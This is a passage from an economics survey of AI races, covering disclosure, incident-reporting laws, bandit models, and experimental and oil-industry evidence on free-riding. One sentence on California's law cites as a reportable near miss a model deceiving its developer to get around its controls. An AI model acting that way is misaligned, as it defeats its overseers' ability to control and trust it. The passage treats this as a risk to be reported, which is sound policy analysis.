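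Firms may wait even longer when failures are hidden, because of a winner's curse. If both firms planned to invest at thirteen months, a firm that won the race would have to consider that its rival might have found a failure and dropped out. The winner would raise its estimate of the probability that the project is bad from 0.30 to 0.40, and would expect to lose 0.10. Firms therefore randomise their investment dates here too.

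Disclosure speeds up investment in this model without making it safer. The firms go ahead with 43 per cent of bad projects whether they disclose every failure or none. When they know more, they invest sooner, until their expected profit is zero again. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that a planner who worries more than the firms about failure may prefer secrecy, because it delays investment. With these numbers, a planner prefers secrecy if they consider the harm from a failure to be more than 2.3 times the benefit from a success.

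The result depends on the firms being identical and on the winner taking everything. Disclosure would always help if a planner could set the date of investment, and it can also help rival firms when the runner-up earns something. Suppose the chance that the project is bad is 0.40 and one firm's disclosure rate is 20 percentage points higher than the other's. Raising both rates equally lowers the firms' combined profit if the runner-up gets less than 7 per cent of the winner's revenue, and raises it if the runner-up gets more than 16 per cent. Between these values, more disclosure helps only up to a point. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policy should first make the race less winner-take-all and only then promote openness.

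They also explain why firms rarely volunteer bad news. If one firm discloses all its failures and the other discloses none, the secretive firm learns from both sets of tests. When the chance of a bad project is again 0.40 and the runner-up earns nothing, the secretive firm's expected profit is 0.064 and the open firm's is zero. A reporting duty that binds only some AI developers could give the others a similar advantage.

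### Warnings that look like tactics

Even if a lab shares a warning, its rival may not believe it, because the lab gains ground if the rival slows down in response. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, models two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

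The labs can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. They fear losing their place in the race, so they set the threshold of risk for acting so high that even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together. Selective disclosure makes this worse, because a lab that shares only its most alarming evidence to strengthen its warning gives its rival a reason to distrust everything it shares.

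Selective reporting can make an alarming test result much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose p is 0.30, and a test flags a dangerous system 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 10 per cent of the time. One alarming result should raise p to 0.77. But if the rival suspects that the lab ran ten independent tests and would report any single alarm, the same result should raise p only to 0.40, because ten tests of a sound system produce at least one false alarm 65 per cent of the time.

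According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. This suggests that labs would gain from agreeing in advance on which tests to run and on publishing every result, including the reassuring ones. Such an agreement would address distrust but not the fear of falling behind. The rivals in Tan's example would still race at p = 0.77, however much they trusted the evidence.

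### Whether to know how close the rival is

Developers can also hide how capable they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology such as advanced AI. Each state has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Safety reduces performance, and the better performer is more likely to win. A disaster harms both states equally.

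The model compares three cases, in which states know both states' capabilities, only their own, or neither. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only their own, because a state that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners is worth the risk.

If states do know their own capability, learning the rival's can raise or lower the risk. For example, suppose that the better performer always wins, which is the extreme case, that capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and that losing to the rival is nine-tenths as bad as a disaster. By the model's formulas, a state of average capability that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.38. If it learns that it is ahead by 0.50, it raises its safety level to 0.56. If it learns that it is ahead by only 0.10, it cuts its safety level to 0.11.

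Which effect is stronger on average depends on how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is safer as long as a performance advantage of 0.10 gives a state less than about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Above that threshold, secrecy is safer. They expect small leads to matter more in the final stages of a race, when researchers know what remains to be done, so publishing capabilities would be most useful early on.

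The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, for instance because both test the technology during the race. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

Secrecy can also make a state fear that it is behind when it is not. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the missile race of the 1950s this way. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40.

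In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the assumption that states choose their safety level only once is important because a state that learns the race is close can't offer to slow down if the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, revealing internal progress that would otherwise stay hidden until deployment supports pacing because a firm can respond when its rival speeds up.

### What incident-reporting rules cover

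Three laws require AI developers to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

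These rules mainly cover outcomes, mostly ones in which someone has already been harmed. California also counts some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Near misses are valuable in the bandit models because they reveal information about the danger while doing little harm. They matter even more if an actual breakdown would be terminal.

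The reports go to public authorities, so rivals learn from them only if the authorities share the information. California's office is to publish anonymised and aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. In Keller and Rady's model, a rival stops as soon as a breakdown occurs, but a developer that hears of one a year later may have kept using a dangerous technology.

Incident reports are also hard to interpret without information about activity. A developer that reports no incidents may have a sound system or may hardly have used it. Mandatory incident reports would therefore be more informative if developers also had to report how widely they used each system, including internally. Possible concealment also makes a lack of reports less informative. In the example with A and B, suppose B knows that A used the technology all year but thinks there is an even chance that A would hide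 a breakdown. A year without a report then lowers B's belief from 0.30 to 0.26, the same drop as if B had been unsure whether A was using the technology at all.

The laws only partly achieve this. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these don't measure the use itself. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training computation, a rough indicator of capability, passes a set threshold.

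In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. In Gan's calibration, requiring every racing lab to raise its spending on safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent, still far above the 4 per cent under a common rule on speed. Publishing capability findings does slow the labs in the model, but Gan notes that it would work less well in practice, because labs publish with a lag, keep some research private and cannot publish without informing foreign rivals.

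A regulator could promptly share incident reports and usage figures, so that developers learned from one another's experience, while keeping exact capability levels confidential. To support an agreed pace, it could tell each developer whether its rivals were keeping to it, without revealing how close behind they were. This policy depends on developers trusting the regulator and on the regulator being able to see how they use their systems internally. Developers' own reports cannot guarantee that the regulator sees this.

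## Do people, firms and AI developers behave as the models say?

The players in these models update their beliefs exactly and always choose the best response to their rivals. Real people and companies do neither reliably, but there is good evidence that they hold back when someone else may run the trial for them. Most of that evidence comes from searches for something valuable, such as oil or a cash prize, rather than from learning about a danger.

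### Free-riding in the laboratory

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the conclusive-breakthrough model of Keller, Rady and Cripps on 100 people at a university in Sydney. Subjects in groups of two or three could switch at any moment between a safe option, which paid 10 a second, and a risky one, which was equally likely to be good or bad. A good risky option paid 2,500 at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one never paid. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average, which has the same effect as discounting.

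In half the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so subjects could learn from their partners' results. In the other half, chance determined the quality of each subject's option separately, so a partner's results carried no information about a subject's own option. Impatience, confusion and dislike of risk should affect both halves equally, so any difference between the halves comes from sharing information.

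With these payoffs, a lone player should stop using the risky option when q, the probability that it is good, falls to 0.233, and a cooperating pair should stop at 0.103. In every Markov perfect equilibrium, at least one member of a pair holds back when q is between 0.233 and 0.343. In that range, subjects who could learn from a partner used the risky option 51 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those who could not. The figures for groups of three were the same after rounding.

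Subjects also seemed to take turns. In pairs with shared information, exactly one member was experimenting for 63 per cent of the time before the first breakthrough, compared with 20 per cent in pairs without it. Only 29 per cent of subjects with shared information experimented until their belief fell to some cutoff and then stopped, compared with 83 per cent of those without it. This counts against the equilibrium with punishments that Hörner and colleagues found to be best for the players, in which everyone experiments until q falls to 0.233.

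The evidence that subjects free-rode at the beliefs where the model predicts it is weaker. Subjects with shared information also used the risky option less when q was so high that experimenting was better whatever the partner did (in pairs, 68 per cent compared with 90 per cent without shared information). As q fell from there into the free-riding range, use of the risky option dropped by 17 percentage points in pairs with shared information and by 12 in pairs without it. In groups of three, the drop was no larger with shared information. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that subjects may have been trying to free-ride in the predicted range but did so imprecisely.

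Mistakes cost the subjects little. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that full cooperation is worth 94 more units of experimental currency to each member of a pair than playing alone. Taking turns loses about 24 to 27 of those units, or roughly 25 Australian cents. AI developers have far more reason to work out what their rivals' results are worth.

### Whether people encourage or discourage each other

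The model of conclusive breakthroughs has no encouragement effect, and Hoelzemann and Klein found none. In the longest game, many subjects kept experimenting after q had fallen below 0.233, but those who could learn from partners did so less than those who could not. The laboratory evidence on this point is mixed, however. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) reports that groups in a 2020 experiment by Kwon kept experimenting at more pessimistic beliefs than the theory predicts.

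Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016), in *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, gave one of two players a lower cost of experimenting to make clear who should go first. They found a significant strategic effect, but also a general bias towards experimenting too little. Hudja, in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, found that people who explore alone also often give up earlier than predicted, perhaps because they dislike risk or update their beliefs too slowly. A study therefore needs a comparison group with nobody to learn from to show that low experimentation is due to free-riding.

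In Brütt's experiment, two partners chose how much effort to put into a project over two stages, and a success paid both of them. Bonatti and Hörner's theory predicts that partners will work less when they can see each other's effort, but Brütt found that they worked harder. They became more pessimistic after seeing effort fail and expected others to do the same, but they did not cut their early effort to prevent this pessimism. Brütt thinks the best explanation is that people lead by example and so create a norm of high effort.

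Brütt's finding weakens the case that secrecy about research effort would speed up the search for new AI methods. But it may not apply to companies competing for the same customers, because the subjects shared every success equally.

All these experiments test breakthroughs, so they cannot show whether people behave as Keller and Rady's model of breakdowns predicts. In that model, a quiet period makes developers bolder, and two rivals experiment at beliefs where one alone would not. The experiments do suggest that people may react too little to what they observe. Suppose a developer changed its log odds of danger by only half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Two years without a breakdown at λ = 0.5 would lower its belief that the technology is dangerous from 0.30 to 0.21, instead of 0.14. A breakdown five times as likely with a dangerous technology would raise that belief from 0.30 to 0.49,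 instead of 0.68. The developer would therefore be slow to start experimenting after a quiet period and to stop after a breakdown.

### A race with a known danger

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a setting closer to AI development. Their 340 participants played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. Each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

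A winner could then lose all its earnings in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

In a nine-round race, which is the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 61 each on average if the maximum risk of a setback is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. Even when the maximum is 90 per cent, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win outright by choosing Unsafe once. Doing so carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback but earns 99 on average, so both players are tempted to stop playing Safe.

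Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no difference. The payoffs suggest one possible reason, which is that players decide for themselves how much of the maximum risk to take. Nor did a separate test of participants' attitudes to risk predict how often they chose Unsafe. When the researchers later added the 10 per cent version, their estimates showed more Unsafe choices there than at the higher levels. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction.)

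The main findings come from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of that player choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead if anything made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

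This experiment most closely matches Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a laggard gambles because it expects to lose, although a disaster in their model harms both sides. The experiment does not test free-riding on information, because participants already knew the danger. It also does not test Tan's claim that a shared catastrophe cancels out when rivals decide whether to go first, because each participant bore the danger alone.

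In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace because each expects that if it breaks away, the other will speed up in response. People in the experiment did tend to copy a rival in this way. The same tendency can also prolong a race that has already begun, because each Unsafe move makes another more likely.

### Language models as stand-ins

Researchers sometimes use language models in place of human subjects because they are cheap and can play thousands of games. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared them with the human participants. This tests whether language models can replace human subjects, but not how the companies that build the models behave.

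People chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but it did not play like a typical person. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none, and all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two.

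The effect of falling behind also depended on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. A simulation could therefore support the view that laggards take more risks than leaders or the view that they take fewer, depending on how the prompt describes the executive.

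Some of these choices may reflect confusion more than strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. They did not run the full test on the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear how far those models share the problem.

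### Oil companies that wait for their neighbours

Companies face much larger stakes than laboratory subjects. When an oil company drills an exploration well, the result also indicates whether there is oil under its rivals' neighbouring blocks, so each company has an incentive to wait for others to drill first. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) uses records of North Sea drilling from 1964 to 1990 to estimate what this incentive cost the industry.

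British rules kept the data from a well confidential for about five years, but Hodgson estimates that companies observed their rivals' results with a probability of 64 per cent. Without the incentive to free-ride, companies would have explored about 1.5 years earlier, and the industry's surplus would have been 52 per cent higher. If companies had seen all of one another's results while free-riding as much as before, the surplus would have been 24 per cent higher, because they would have drilled fewer wells in barren areas.

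The 52 per cent figure comes from simulating an estimated model, because nobody has observed the North Sea without free-riding. It depends on companies weighing the value of waiting roughly as the model assumes. Hodgson also cites work by Hendricks and Porter on the Gulf of Mexico, where companies became much more likely to explore as their leases approached expiry. A waiting game would produce this pattern, but a company might also put off a large expense until the deadline for other reasons.

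In the simulations, replacing the five-year confidentiality period with immediate publication would have raised the surplus by 28 per cent, but extending it to 7.5 years would also have been an improvement. Immediate publication speeds up learning, while a long delay gives companies less reason to wait for each other's results. Publishing information about AI incidents after a moderate delay might have the same drawbacks as the five-year period if developers were willing to wait for the information.

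Evidence from fracking is less favourable to the models. Covert (2015), in *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms*, studied how oil companies in North Dakota learned to choose the inputs for their wells between 2005 and 2012. By the end, they were earning only 60 per cent of the profits that better choices would have brought. They favoured choices with higher expected profits and less uncertainty, whereas a company that wanted to learn would sometimes choose an option because it was uncertain.

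Companies that give no weight to the value of information will experiment too little even without rivals to learn from, so the missing 40 per cent does not measure the loss from free-riding. Other studies do find strategic behaviour. Hodgson found that North Sea companies were more likely to drill where the outcome was more uncertain, and cites work by Steck that found significant free-riding in fracking.

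Covert also found that most companies gave too much weight to their own results. If AI developers do the same, they will learn less than they should from a rival's accident. They will behave as if ρ, the correlation between their systems' risks, were lower than it is, and each may not change course until it has an accident of its own.

These companies were learning where to find oil or how to produce it cheaply. The closest example of learning from a rival's breakdown is still Keller and Rady's example of Airbus and its batteries, but that was a single decision, and Airbus may also have wanted to avoid trouble with safety regulators.

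### What the conduct of AI developers can reveal

AI development offers far fewer comparable decisions to study than oil drilling. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and outsiders see little of how these companies use them internally. An incident or a pause may fit several models and may also have an ordinary commercial explanation.

| Conduct | Would fit | Would count against | Other explanations |
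|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals slow down after one company's accident | Keller and Rady; Abraham and colleagues | Tan, unless liability or prize-sharing follows | Customers or regulators turn against the whole industry |
| Everyone halts, then restarts | Fudenberg and Koh; Liski and Salanié | Keller and Rady, unless tests or repairs lower p | Companies need time to fix security flaws |
| A developer lets its rival release first | Choi and colleagues, at some beliefs | Tan, if the prize is large | Its own system is not ready |
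| Developers slow down after public appeals | Fudenberg and Koh, where racing and pacing are both equilibria | Tan | They expect new regulation |

Which companies pause after an accident can help show why they paused. If only the company that had the accident pauses, the cost of repairing its security may be enough to explain the pause. If rivals with similar systems pause and those with different systems do not, it is more plausible that the rivals learned from the accident. A fall in customers' trust would presumably affect all the companies.

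A few cases would not show whether rivals slow down after an accident because they are learning about the danger or only because they are protecting their reputations. Suppose the probability of a slowdown is 0.8 if they are learning and 0.6 if they are only protecting their reputations. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would give learning a probability of 57 per cent after one slowdown and 70 per cent after three in a row. The second figure assumes that the three cases are independent, which is unlikely when the same few companies are involved each time.

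The clusters of releases that Qi cites are also hard to interpret. Developers that release within weeks of each other can hardly be waiting to learn from the use of their rivals' releases. When λ = 0.5, a month without a breakdown lowers p only from 0.30 to 0.29. The clusters fit the fear of missing out in Choi and colleagues' model, but they could also arise without any strategic motive, for instance if several companies received similar new chips at about the same time.

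A company's stated policies give some indication of what it believes about the race. Axios reported that Anthropic promised to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, which suggests that Anthropic sees itself in a preemption race. The promise does not show what the company would do if a rival caught up.

Developers' public support for pacing is weaker evidence, because a developer can endorse a slower pace and keep racing until others slow down. The White House accord does not resolve this, because a company could comply fully and still race.
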